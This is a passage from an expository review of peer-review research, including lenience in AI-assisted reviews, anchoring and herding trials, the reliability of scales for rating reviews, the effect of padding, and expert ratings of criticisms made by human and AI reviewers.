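Sharma and colleagues argue that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers, whether or not the papers are AI-assisted, and that AI-assisted papers are more often weak. They set aside one human review of each paper as a measure of its quality. By this measure, about 52% of the AI-assisted papers in the comparison were in the weakest group, against 28% of the others. AI-assisted reviews scored papers in that group 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, and scored other papers about the same. These two differences alone would produce an apparent favouritism of about 0.11 points (0.24 × 0.45), which is close to the 0.096 that remained.

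The explanation probably accounts for most of the effect, though some favouritism could remain. Separate regressions still found a significant bias of about 0.5 points among papers of middling quality. The comparison within papers found no significant bias in that group. It is more trustworthy because it holds the paper fixed, but it included only 131 AI-assisted papers of that quality.

Sharma and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to review papers by itself. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. For a sample of ICLR 2025 papers, its scores were 2.25 points higher than the human scores for AI-assisted papers and 1.62 points higher for the rest. A reviewer who gave every paper 6.5 without reading it would produce a similar pattern, exceeding the average human scores in the table by 2.35 points for AI-assisted papers and 1.38 for the others. GPT-4o's larger gap for AI-assisted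 papers therefore may not reflect favouritism. Among accepted ICLR papers, where quality varied less, it showed no such difference.

The same careless reviewer would show no bias in Alharbi's experiment, because they would give every version of a paper 6.5. Anyone testing an AI critic for bias should therefore first check that its verdicts depend on the quality of the work.

When an area chair's written decision appeared to be AI-assisted, the paper's odds of acceptance were also slightly higher, at about 1.24 times those of other papers with similar scores. The chairs don't seem to have simply copied an AI's verdict, because when GPT-4o was given the reviews of 230 papers, it recommended accepting 44, while the chairs had accepted 107.

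Developers who want to hide which model wrote a piece of work face the same problem as journals. They can easily remove the model's name, but if word frequencies can suggest that a text is AI-assisted, a judge may also recognise a model's style.

### Welcome and unwelcome results

For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 referees to review a short, invented paper about whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it later. All of them reviewed for a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology, and most behaviourists rejected the idea that rewards have this effect. Every referee got the same introduction and methods, but some saw results that supported the behaviourist view, some saw results that contradicted it, and the rest saw no results. Mahoney made the two sets of results by swapping the labels on two curves and the matching data.

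The paper also contained a real mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. According to the paper, the researchers had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible.

| | Supportive results | Contrary results | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the methods (0–6) | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Rating of the scientific contribution (0–6) | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation (0 = reject, 6 = accept) | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
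| Referees who noted the mistake | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 14 (71%) | 5 of 14 (36%) |

Referees who disliked the results rated identical methods lower and were nearly three times as likely to point out the mistake. The difference in detection was only just significant, with so few referees. Two more groups of referees read papers with ambiguous results and a discussion that favoured one side or the other. These papers got the lowest recommendations (0.5 and 1.4), and the direction of the discussion made no significant difference.

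A larger trial confirmed the main finding. Emerson and colleagues (2010), whose work EASE summarises, sent each of 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a report on an invented trial, and 210 returned reviews. The versions differed only in whether the main result was positive or showed no difference between treatments.

| | Positive result | No difference |
|---|---|---|
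| Recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Planted errors found, on average | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Rating of the methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |

Mahoney's referees were defending a theory, whereas the orthopaedic reviewers may just have found a positive result more interesting. In both experiments, reviewers reported errors less than half as often when the result was welcome. They may have searched less carefully, or noticed the errors but not thought them worth mentioning in a favourable review. Neuroskeptic's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* describes a later experiment at a psychology conference that also suggests a preference for positive results.

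A single detection rate can therefore be misleading, because a reviewer who finds 60% of the errors in papers with unwelcome conclusions might find only 30% in papers with welcome ones. Confirmation bias could also affect people who check an AI system's work. For example, staff at a company that hopes to release a model may examine a reassuring safety assessment less carefully than an alarming one. A developer could test an AI critic for this bias by planting the same error in two reports with opposite conclusions and comparing how often the critic finds it.

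Mahoney suggested having referees assess the question and the methods before they see the results. His third group, which saw no results, gives some idea of the effect. Those referees were about as favourable as the ones who saw supportive results, but only 36% noted the mistake. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the other groups also saw a table with data for 12 children, which gave them a second clue. Still, hiding the results may lead reviewers to treat papers more equally without making them as careful as they are with a result they dislike.

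Hiding the results doesn't stop reviewers from imagining them. One of Mahoney's referees said the study would deserve publication only if the rewarded children's performance got worse. Others complained about having to judge half a paper. In 2016 the journal *BMC Psychology* launched a pilot in which editors and reviewers first assessed papers without the results. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) announced the pilot before it had produced any evidence.

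### First scores and first speakers

Conference reviewers usually record a score before they read the authors' reply or discuss the paper. This keeps their first opinions independent, but it could also cause "anchoring", the tendency to start from an initial estimate and adjust it too little. At NeurIPS in 2016, reviewers changed their scores in fewer than 10% of reviews after the authors replied. Anchoring could explain this, or many of the replies may have been unconvincing.

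Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, separated the two explanations in an experiment with 108 computer science researchers, mostly PhD students. Each reviewed an invented paper whose main result appeared in an animated graph. Half saw the working animation, in which the paper's method raised a rating by 0.4 points. The other half saw only its first frame, which showed a gain of 0.02. After this second group had submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, showed them the animation and invited them to revise their scores. Because the fault seemed to be technical, they had no reason to penalise the paper's authors for it.

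| | Frozen graph, first score | Same reviewers, revised score | Working graph from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation of the evidence (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from those of reviewers who had seen the working graph from the start (*p* = 0.61 for both measures). Yet 39 of the 54 reviewers who first saw the frozen graph did not change their overall score. So a reviewer who keeps the same score after a reply may have a good reason.

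The trial cannot rule out anchoring, because the scores varied more than Liu and colleagues had expected. They measured the gap between the groups as the chance that a random reviewer from the working-graph group gave a higher score than a random reviewer from the other group, counting ties as half. For the overall score, this chance was 59% before the revision and 50% after it, but the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 40% to 61%, so the original gap could have remained. The evidence scores are more informative, because the chance fell from 64% to 49%, and the upper limit of the interval for the second figure was 59%, below the original 64%.

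Reviewers may also be more stubborn at a real conference, where accepting an author's correction may mean admitting a mistake in front of colleagues. In the trial, they could blame the software for their first score.

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the first reviewer to speak sways the others. They selected 1,544 papers at the 2020 ICML conference that seemed near the acceptance threshold and had received differing scores. They asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion for a random half of the papers, and the most negative reviewer for the rest. In both groups, they later asked the reviewer at the other extreme to contribute, so that both would take part and only the order would differ.

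Many reviewers complied. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. But the acceptance rate was slightly higher when critics spoke first (25%) than when supporters did (21%). The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.122). Judging by the confidence interval, having a supporter speak first could raise the acceptance rate by about one percentage point at most. Average scores rose by 0.01 in both groups.

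The discussions did bring reviewers closer together. The standard deviation of a paper's scores fell by about a fifth in both groups, and the first speakers moved towards the average. But this agreement may not extend beyond the people in the discussion. Stelmakh and colleagues mention an earlier study in which reviewers of the quality of medical care discussed their cases in pairs. The reviewers came to agree more with their partners but no more with reviewers in other pairs.

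The ICML trial cannot show whether its result depended on reviewers writing their reviews beforehand, because all of them had done so. The result differs from those of earlier studies of group discussions, which found that the first proposal influenced the outcome, but in some of those studies the first speakers had volunteered and may have been more forceful. Reviewers can still be influenced after recording a score. In another experiment, which Liu and colleagues cite, 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from other reviewers who did not exist.

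Recording a judgement first is still an easy precaution, and neither trial found that it did harm. AI critics can write their critiques before seeing one another's. A human judge could write down an opinion of the work before reading a critique, though this takes time and may be impossible when the judge cannot assess the work without help.

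## Scales for rating reviews and the reliability of the people who use them

Journals and funders often rate the reviews they receive, for instance to decide whom to invite again. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which over 60% of 30 funding organisations said they rated every review. Researchers also use ratings, as in the BMJ's trial of reviewer training, which relied partly on editors' scores to judge whether reviews had improved. Developers of AI critics face the same task, because they need to tell good critiques from bad ones to train or choose a good critic.

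### The Review Quality Instrument

The best-known scale is the Review Quality Instrument (RQI), which Susan van Rooyen, Nick Black and Fiona Godlee developed at the BMJ and published in 1999. In *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports*, Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues (2015) reproduce an eight-item version. A rater, usually an editor, scores each item from 1 to 5.

| Item | What the rater considers | What earns a 5 |
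|---|---|---|
| 1 | Importance of the research question | Extensive discussion |
| 2 | Originality of the paper | Extensive discussion with references |
| 3 | Strengths and weaknesses of the methods | Comprehensive coverage |
| 4 | Comments on writing, organisation, tables and figures | Extensive, useful comments |
| 5 | Constructiveness | Very constructive comments |
| 6 | Evidence from the paper to support the comments | Support for every comment |
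| 7 | Comments on the authors' interpretation of the results | Extensive discussion |
| 8 | Tone | Courtesy |

None of the items measures whether the criticisms are true. Item 6 comes closest, but a reviewer can support a false criticism with evidence. For example, a reviewer might quote a trial's sample size and complain that it is too small, having missed a calculation elsewhere in the paper that shows it is adequate. An editor who knew about the calculation might mark the review down, but one who didn't could give it a 5.

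Finding another serious error also adds little to a review's RQI score. The overall score is usually the mean of the first seven items, so a reviewer who gains a full point on item 3 by spotting a flaw in the methods raises the overall score by only 1/7 of a point, or about 0.14. This may explain why training in the BMJ's trial, which used the RQI, improved error detection much more than the scores editors gave the reviews.

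Editors agree about RQI scores to varying degrees. Researchers usually measure this with weighted kappa, which treats a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. In its most common form,

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two raters' scores) / (average squared difference if their scores were paired at random)

*Tools used to assess the quality of peer review reports* (Superchi, González and colleagues, 2019) lists a weighted kappa of 0.83 between raters for an early version of the RQI, and 1.00 when the same rater scored a review twice. In a later BMJ trial, however, two editors' kappas for the first seven items ranged from 0.38 to 0.67. Kowalczuk and colleagues had two senior editorial staff at the publisher BioMed Central rate 800 reviews from three journals, and their kappas were generally around 0.4 or higher. At a kappa of 0.4, the average squared difference between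 two raters' scores is still 60% of what random pairing would produce. The two raters settled on what each score should mean before rating reviews from the third journal, and their agreement then improved on six of the eight items but remained moderate.

The early version also had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84. Alpha measures how closely the items rise and fall together, and seven items with an average correlation of about 0.43 would produce this value. A high alpha isn't evidence of validity, because alpha would also be high if editors gave high marks on every item to reviews they liked, whatever their reasons for liking them.

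Disagreement between raters can change a study's conclusion. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared reviews from a journal that revealed reviewers' identities to authors with reviews from a similar journal that didn't. Reviews from the first journal scored 5% higher (*p* = 0.042) when the two raters' scores were averaged. But the difference was significant in one rater's scores (*p* = 0.02) and not in the other's (*p* = 0.39), and the researchers concluded that it might not be genuine.

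At each of these two journals, they also chose 100 papers that had one reviewer suggested by the authors and one suggested by someone else. About two thirds of the author-suggested reviewers recommended acceptance and only 2–5% recommended rejection, making them much more favourable than the other reviewers of the same papers. The two groups got similar RQI scores, so if authors were choosing lenient reviewers, the scores did not reflect it.

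### Editors' overall scores and other scales

Many journals ask an editor to give each review a single overall score. In *Quality Assessment of Reviewers' Reports Using a Simple Instrument*, a 2006 study at the *Dutch Journal of Medicine*, three editors each rated the same 247 reviews on a five-point scale. Superchi and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.62 between editors, and of 0.66 to 0.88 between the same editor's first and second ratings of a review. So a single overall score can be about as reliable as a longer questionnaire.

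The instructions for that scale list faulty reasoning as a reason for the lowest score, which is at least a step towards checking the criticisms. But another reason they list is that the reviewer "totally disagrees with the opinion of other reviewers and editor". By that standard, the only reviewer to notice a fatal error might get the lowest score.

Superchi and colleagues searched the medical literature for every tool used to rate peer reviews and found 23 scales and one checklist. None of the 24 defined review quality. Only one, the RQI, had a published account of its development, and 16 had no instructions explaining what each score meant. Six had a single overall question, and the other 18 had 4 to 26 items.

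Superchi and colleagues sorted the 132 items in these 18 tools into nine groups. Eleven tools covered how detailed or thorough the comments were, nine covered whether they were constructive, and seven covered whether the reviewer finished on time. Only one covered comments on the statistics. None of the groups is about whether the criticisms are true, though a few items touch on this, such as one from the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* about whether the reviewer commented "accurately and productively" on the authors' interpretation of their data. An editor can tell from the date whether a review was on time, but checking its accuracy may take as long as reviewing the paper.

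The same group later proposed a definition of review quality and asked editors and authors whether they agreed with it (Superchi, Hren and colleagues, 2020, *Development of ARCADIA*). Another attempt at a better scale, *Development and Validation of a Scoring Rubric for Editorial Evaluation*, argues that experts' ratings depend on their experiences, values and priorities, so editors may never agree closely. That seems right for judging whether a comment is constructive, but less so for judging whether it is correct.

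### Whether highly rated reviewers find more errors

In *Reliability of editors' subjective quality ratings of peer reviews of manuscripts* (1998), Callaham, Baxt and colleagues used planted errors to test whether editors' ratings of reviews were valid. For three and a half years, editors at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* scored every review from 1 to 5, covering 4,161 reviews by 395 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 124 also reviewed an invented manuscript with planted flaws, presumably the propranolol trial that Baxt and colleagues described the same year.

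Reviewers' average ratings correlated at 0.53 with the number of flaws they reported, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many as poorly rated ones. This is the best evidence that editors' ratings measure something real. The ratings partly predicted how well a reviewer would find planted errors, even though the editors were mostly or entirely rating reviews of other manuscripts and weren't counting planted errors.

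The correlation is for a reviewer's average rating, however, and a single rating is less informative. Ratings of the same reviewer had an intraclass correlation of 0.44, and the reviewers had about 10.5 ratings each. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 10.5 such ratings has a reliability of about 0.89. A single rating should therefore have a correlation with the number of flaws of about

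0.53 × √(0.44 / 0.89) ≈ 0.37

The true figure may be even lower. Callaham and colleagues say that the reviewer accounted for 20% of the variation in ratings. They apparently got this by squaring the intraclass correlation of 0.44, although an intraclass correlation normally gives the share of variation without squaring. If 20% is right, the estimate falls to about 0.28.

An editor can wait for ten ratings before deciding which reviewers to invite, but a judge has to decide about a single critique. The study also counted only the flaws that reviewers reported, so it doesn't show whether editors gave lower ratings to reviewers who made false criticisms.

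Reviewers who recommended acceptance less often got somewhat higher ratings from editors (a correlation of −0.34), as did those whose recommendations matched the editor's decisions more often (0.26). But Callaham and colleagues found that neither measure was closely related to finding flaws, and concluded that neither could replace the editors' ratings. A developer who scored an AI critic by how often the judge followed its advice would be using a similar measure.

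### Rating 9,870 reviews at NeurIPS

Goldberg and colleagues ran a much larger study at NeurIPS in 2022. They recruited 7,740 volunteers, who produced 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews. The volunteers received each review together with the paper, and rated the review before the conference announced its acceptance decisions.

| Evaluators | Number | What they rated |
|---|---|---|
| Area chairs | 493 | Reviews of one paper they were handling |
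| Reviewers | 2,395 | Other people's reviews of one paper they had reviewed |
| Authors | 3,429 | All reviews of up to two of their own papers |
| Outside evaluators | 1,423 | All reviews of one paper they had not handled |

Each evaluator gave the review an overall score from 1 (generic or dismissive) to 7 (led to a real improvement in the paper or supplied information crucial to the decision). They also rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the review showed an understanding of the paper, covered everything required, supported its evaluations and gave constructive feedback.

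Unlike the RQI, this form mentions truth. The questionnaire that Goldberg and colleagues reproduce describes a well-supported review as one whose objective arguments are correct and based on the paper's content. But correctness appears in only part of one line of guidance for one of four criteria. Nobody independently established which criticisms were correct, so the study can't show whether evaluators checked them.

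### Padded reviews

Goldberg and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether evaluators give higher scores to longer reviews even when the extra length adds nothing. They took one review of each of ten papers and wrote a padded version by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract, writing out the answers to multiple-choice questions in full and announcing each point before making it. One padded review opens with "Let me begin my review by providing some context". The padding raised the average length from 268 words to 755.

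In a randomized experiment, 458 outside evaluators scored either the original or the padded version of the reviews. The padded reviews received an average overall score of 4.29, compared with 3.73 for the originals.

| Measure | Increase from padding | Chance that a padded review scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–7) | 0.56 | 64% |
| Coverage | 0.83 | 71% |
| Constructiveness | 0.37 | 60% |
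| Substantiation | 0.31 | 59% |
| Understanding | 0.25 | 57% |

The percentages in the right-hand column come from comparing random pairs of evaluators who saw different versions of the same review. Ties count as half, so 50% would mean no effect. All five increases were statistically significant.

Coverage scores rose most, perhaps because a padded review looks more complete to someone skimming it. The increase in substantiation scores is more worrying because the padding contained no new evidence. An evaluator who compared each criticism with the paper should have found both versions equally well supported. More experienced evaluators were less affected, but people who had served as area chairs still gave padded reviews an extra 0.39 points, compared with 0.58 for those who had served as reviewers.

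Padding a review raised its score by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, which is large compared with how much most reviews differ in quality. Goldberg and colleagues estimated that the quality evaluators agree on has a variance of 0.581, or a standard deviation of 0.76 points, so padding added nearly three quarters of a standard deviation. If quality follows a normal distribution, padding would raise an average review's score to that of an unpadded review better than about 77% of the others.

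The trial used only ten reviews, all fairly short before they were padded, and padding a 1,000-word review might just annoy people. The evaluators had not reviewed the papers themselves, and their scores had no consequences. An area chair who had to act on a review might read it more carefully. But people who rate AI critiques for a developer often have no stake in the work either, and a model can easily add 500 words. AI judges also tend to prefer longer answers.

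### Authors' ratings of reviews of their own papers

Authors gave much higher scores to reviews that recommended accepting their papers. The favourable reviews might have been better, so Goldberg and colleagues looked for closely matched pairs of reviews. In each pair, one review recommended accepting a paper, the other recommended rejecting it, and the same author had rated both. The longer review was at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter. At least two non-authors had also rated each review, and their average scores for the two were within a point of each other.

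In the 418 pairs that met these conditions, authors scored the rejecting review 1.41 points lower on average than the accepting one. They preferred the accepting review 82% of the time, counting ties as half. They also scored rejecting reviews about a point lower on each of the four criteria, including understanding (1.12) and substantiation (1.28). Other evaluators' scores were not strongly related to a review's recommendation.

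Some of this gap could reflect knowledge instead of bias. Authors know their papers best, and may notice that a rejecting review rests on a misreading that outside evaluators missed. The matching can't rule this out, because it relies on those evaluators to measure quality. But 1.41 points is nearly twice the standard deviation of review quality. To explain a gap that large, misreadings would have to be very common in rejecting reviews and hard for anyone else to spot.

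The same problem affects studies in which authors rate AI reviews of their own work. Goldberg and colleagues mention one where authors found GPT-4's reviews more helpful than some human reviews. They point out that GPT-4's reviews might have been rated higher because they were more positive or contained more filler. A developer could reduce both risks by having third parties rate the reviews and by comparing only reviews of similar length that make the same recommendation.

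### How much evaluators disagreed

To measure disagreement, Goldberg and colleagues took every case in which two evaluators rated the same two reviews. They counted a disagreement when each evaluator gave a higher score to a different review. Evaluators disagreed in 28% to 32% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. Random scores would give 50%. In an earlier study of NeurIPS 2016, reviewers comparing papers disagreed 25% to 30% of the time.

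These figures leave out ties, which made up 29% of comparisons for the overall score and 37% to 40% for the criteria. Evaluators probably declare ties most often when two reviews are close in quality, which is also when they would be most likely to disagree. If the form had forced them to choose, they would probably have disagreed more.

Goldberg and colleagues also fitted the model that Cortes and Lawrence had used for papers, which divides each score into quality, the evaluator's leniency and the evaluator's own opinion (including any random noise). For outside evaluators, leniency had 0.44 times the variance of quality, and individual opinion had 1.47 times. The reliability of one rating is the share of the total variance that comes from quality:

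1 / (1 + 0.44 + 1.47) ≈ 0.34

By the Spearman–Brown formula, three ratings of the same review would have an average with a reliability of

(3 × 0.34) / (1 + 2 × 0.34) ≈ 0.61

The table sets this beside the figures from the 2014 experiment, in which reviewers scored papers.

| | Ratings of reviews, 2022 | Ratings of papers, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of quality | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of leniency | 0.44 | 0.19 |
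| Variance of individual opinion | 1.47 | 1.01 |
| Reliability of one rating | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Reliability of three ratings | 0.61 | 0.71 |

Reviews may not be harder to rate than papers, despite the apparent difference in reliability. The 0.45 for papers is probably too high, since the correlation between the two 2014 committees' average scores implied only about 0.29. With the lower figure, reliability is similarly low for reviews and papers.

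A reliability of 0.75 would require about six outside evaluators per review. Authors varied more in leniency than outside evaluators did (0.78 times the variance of quality), so one author's rating has a reliability of about 0.31. Removing differences in leniency would raise the reliability of one outside evaluator's rating to 1 / (1 + 1.47), or 0.41. Researchers comparing two AI critics can remove these differences by having the same people rate both, since a harsh evaluator will then be equally harsh to each.

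Adding evaluators would not correct for padding, because averaging their scores doesn't remove a shared preference for long reviews. In the model, quality is whatever evaluators agree on, so this preference counts as part of a review's quality.

Evaluators might also disagree because they weigh the criteria differently, with some caring most about coverage and others about constructive advice. To test this, Goldberg and colleagues found the single rule that best converted the four criterion scores into an overall score, requiring only that a better score on one criterion never lowered the overall score. Evaluators' overall scores differed from the rule's by 0.45 points on average. For NeurIPS papers, the average difference was 0.40 points, adjusted to the same scale.

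This discrepancy is fairly small. The variance model implies that outside evaluators' scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3, so always guessing the average score would be off by about one point. Evaluators seem to disagree more about how well a review meets each criterion than about how much each criterion matters. If so, splitting an overall rating into separate questions will not remove most of the disagreement, at least when the questions are this broad. A narrower alternative is to have experts rate each criticism separately, starting with whether it is correct.

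### When a longer review is a better one

A preference for long reviews is sometimes reasonable, because a reviewer who has read a paper closely usually has more to say about it. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that length can be a sign of quality as well as an easy way to imitate it.

In *On the peer review reports*, Maddi and Miotti (2023) tested whether papers with longer reviews have more citations, using review lengths from Publons, a website where researchers record the reviews they have written. They argue that longer reviews reflect more requests for changes, which should improve the published paper and so earn it more citations. After allowing for the journal's impact factor, the field, the year and other features, they found that papers with longer reviews had more citations in eight of nine statistical models, though two of those eight results were significant only at the 10%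 level.

The effect was small. Doubling a review's length went with about 3% more citations among reviews of 200 to 3,000 words, and 7% more among those of 500 to 3,000, in the two models that used a negative binomial distribution, a common choice for counts such as citations. Maddi and Miotti left out reviews under 200 words, 36% of the total, after a preliminary analysis showed no relationship between length and citations among them.

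The study also can't show that long reviews caused the extra citations. Reviewers may write more about papers that interest them, and interesting papers get cited more. The data covered only published papers, and some reviewers may have recorded only the reviews they were proud of. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) reports a similar association based on what reviewers asked for instead of how much they wrote, but it is also a correlation among published papers.

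These findings are compatible with the padding trial. When reviewers have no reason to pad, longer reviews may be more thorough on average, and an evaluator who uses length as a clue will often be right. The clue becomes less useful once reviewers learn that length is rewarded. A human reviewer has to spend time padding each review, whereas training could teach an AI critic to pad every critique it writes.

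Developers would do better to measure raters' bias toward length directly than to penalise length, which would discourage thorough critiques along with padded ones. For example, an editor could shorten a sample of the critic's critiques without removing any criticisms. Half the raters, chosen at random, could then score the originals while the other half scored the shortened versions. If the shortened versions scored lower, raters would be giving the critic credit for filler.

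### Automatic measures of review quality

Because human ratings are slow and unreliable, some researchers have tried to measure review quality automatically. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes six measures, two for each of three criteria.

| Criterion | Simple measure | Measure that uses a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Substantiveness | Length in characters | Number of separate points |
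| Actionability | Number of requests to the authors | How readily authors could act on each comment |
| Grounding | Number of references to specific sections, figures, pages or lines | How clearly each comment relates to a part of the paper |

Each review's score was the average of six measures, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The highest-scoring review was ten pages long, and the reviewed paper's authors offered the reviewer co-authorship in response. The lowest-scoring review gave its paper a marginally favourable rating, and its only text was "I will add it tomorrow".

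Kuznetsov and colleagues used these scores to test the common complaint that reviews at AI conferences are getting worse. They sampled about 1,000 reviews a year from ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for conferences on language processing, and found no consistent decline in the median score. They suggest that reviews may have improved in some ways and deteriorated in others they didn't measure. Or the share of bad reviews may have stayed constant while the number of papers grew, so that more authors now receive one.

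To check the measures, they compared the average scores with human ratings of 100 reviews. The correlation was 0.6 with ratings collected by another research group, and between 0.5 and 0.8 with ratings by three experts who followed new guidelines. These correlations are high given how unreliable such ratings can be. If a single human rating has a reliability of 0.34, as at NeurIPS, its correlation with any measure should not be much above 0.59 (the square root of 0.34), unless the measure shares the rater's errors. The experts were probably more consistent than the NeurIPS volunteers.

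However, a high correlation shows that the measures predict people's opinions of a review, and those opinions may be wrong. Length is one of the six measures, and people overrate padded reviews, so part of the agreement could come from a shared bias. Kuznetsov and colleagues recognise that length can mislead, so they also count separate points. They warn that people could game the scores and advise against using them to identify bad reviews.

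None of the six measures depends on whether a criticism is true. "Grounding" here means that a comment refers to a specific part of the paper. The comment "the proof of Lemma 3 on page 5 fails when *n* = 1; please correct it" would score well on grounding and actionability even if the proof were sound. A language model trained to write specific, actionable comments could produce many false criticisms like this one.

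*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of ways to test AI research systems, makes a similar distinction between how good a review seems and whether its criticisms are correct. It describes ReviewEval, an evaluation method that scores reviews partly on factual accuracy. Five experts also compared reviews of 30 papers for that project, but they recorded their preferences and did not independently check the facts, so their judgments can't confirm that the automatic accuracy scores are right. The survey also covers GEM, which measures how much information a review shares with other reviews of the same paper. This helps when there is no single correct review, but it could penalise a reviewer who is the only one to find a real error.

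Agreement between two models doesn't guarantee that their scores are right either. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* used a language model to split reviews into separate comments and score each for qualities such as constructiveness and how much work the requested revisions would take. Scores from Claude and Qwen, which come from different companies, were positively correlated. This makes it less likely that the scores reflect the quirks of one model, but both models could still score the same plausible but mistaken comment highly.

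Researchers could test for this with a variation on the padding trial that adds criticisms instead of filler. Half the copies of each review would get one false but plausible criticism, and the other half would get a true one of about the same length, so that length doesn't affect the result. People or models would then rate the copies. If both versions got similar scores, the ratings would not be measuring whether criticisms are true.

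## Expert ratings of individual criticisms by human and AI reviewers

A rating of a whole review doesn't show which of its criticisms are true. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) therefore had 45 scientists spend a total of 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers' criticisms were wrong about twice as often as those of the best human reviewer, but were more often about something important. The AI reviewers also repeated one another much more than the human reviewers did.

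### Three questions about each criticism

The journals had published the papers' reviews, and the authors had posted their original manuscripts online. Kim and colleagues split the first-round reviews, from at most three reviewers per paper, into separate criticisms. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the same manuscripts. They could open the supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, excluding the publishers' sites. But the papers appeared between 2020 and 2025, so the models may have seen some of them, or their reviews, in training.

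Each scientist worked on papers from a familiar subfield and answered up to three questions about each criticism:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? The instructions said to answer no if there was any doubt.
2. If it is correct, how significant is it? A significant criticism would help to improve the paper. A marginally significant one might concern a typo, and the review would be better without one that is not significant.
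3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer support it with enough evidence?

The scientists didn't rate the significance of incorrect criticisms, because a serious accusation is no use to an author if it is false. They also didn't assess the evidence for criticisms an author could safely ignore. Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, has the highest level of significance and comes with enough evidence.

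Two reviews of a paper on simulating molecules show how much the criticisms could differ. A human reviewer wrote two sentences saying that the paper should compare its method with Car–Parrinello molecular dynamics, a common technique for similar problems, or at least mention it. An AI reviewer wrote that the program could fail if the examples it had learned from became too similar, because it could not then reliably solve its central equation. The AI reviewer quoted the manuscript, the code and a software library's documentation, discussed each quotation in a paragraph, and reported that a small test had made the code fail. The scientists could tell human and AI reviews apart, so their opinions of AI may have influenced their ratings.

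### Less often correct but more often significant

After rating the criticisms of a paper, each scientist named its best and worst human reviewers. The table compares these reviewers with the models, using averages across papers. The significance scores cover only correct criticisms, and the evidence figures cover only those that were also at least marginally significant.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
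|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 significantly outperformed the top-rated human in fully positive criticisms (*p* = 0.009). The other two models did not differ significantly from the top-rated human, and all three did clearly better than the lowest-rated human.

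Counting the ratings that survive each step shows where GPT-5.2 gained its lead.

| | Top-rated human | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 1,139 | 442 |
| Correct | 1,066 (94%) | 384 (87%) |
| Correct and significant | 570 (50%) | 260 (59%) |
| Fully positive | 544 (48%) | 259 (59%) |

GPT-5.2 fell behind on correctness and overtook the human on significance. The question about evidence eliminated hardly any of the remaining criticisms.

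The top-rated humans still made about twice as many fully positive criticisms. Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five criticisms and told the models to include only significant ones. The models averaged 4.2 criticisms per paper, while human reviewers, who had not been told to leave out typos, averaged 8.8. The limit probably raised the models' percentages, because a reviewer who lists only the most important problems has less room for trivial ones, though Kim and colleagues describe the limit as a stricter standard for the models. However, when they later allowed GPT-5.4 up to 15 criticisms, a model that judged the results found no drop in the fully positive share. It would be fairer to compare the models with each human reviewer's five most important criticisms.

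The models did less well when the scientists judged whole reviews. GPT-5.2's review matched or beat the top-rated human review on 48.6% of papers, Claude's on 32.1% and Gemini's on 30.3%, according to *Expert Annotation Study*, a summary on the website of CMU Paper Reviewer, a reviewing tool that the team released. The scientists may have valued the extra criticisms in the human reviews, which a percentage doesn't measure.

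Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures may not describe current AI reviewers. However, newer versions did not consistently score higher on PeerReview Bench, an automated benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from the ratings.

### Agreement between raters and the kappa paradox

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated every criticism, giving 908 pairs of ratings. Both scientists called the criticism correct in 743 pairs and incorrect in 36, and they disagreed in the other 129. They agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa was only 0.28, which is "fair" agreement by a common convention, but Gwet's AC1 was 0.82, which is "almost perfect" by the same convention.

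The two coefficients differ because the scientists rated about 89% of the criticisms correct. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement assumes that raters who guess would still call 89% of criticisms correct, so they would often agree by accident:

chance agreement = 0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80

kappa = (0.858 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) ≈ 0.28

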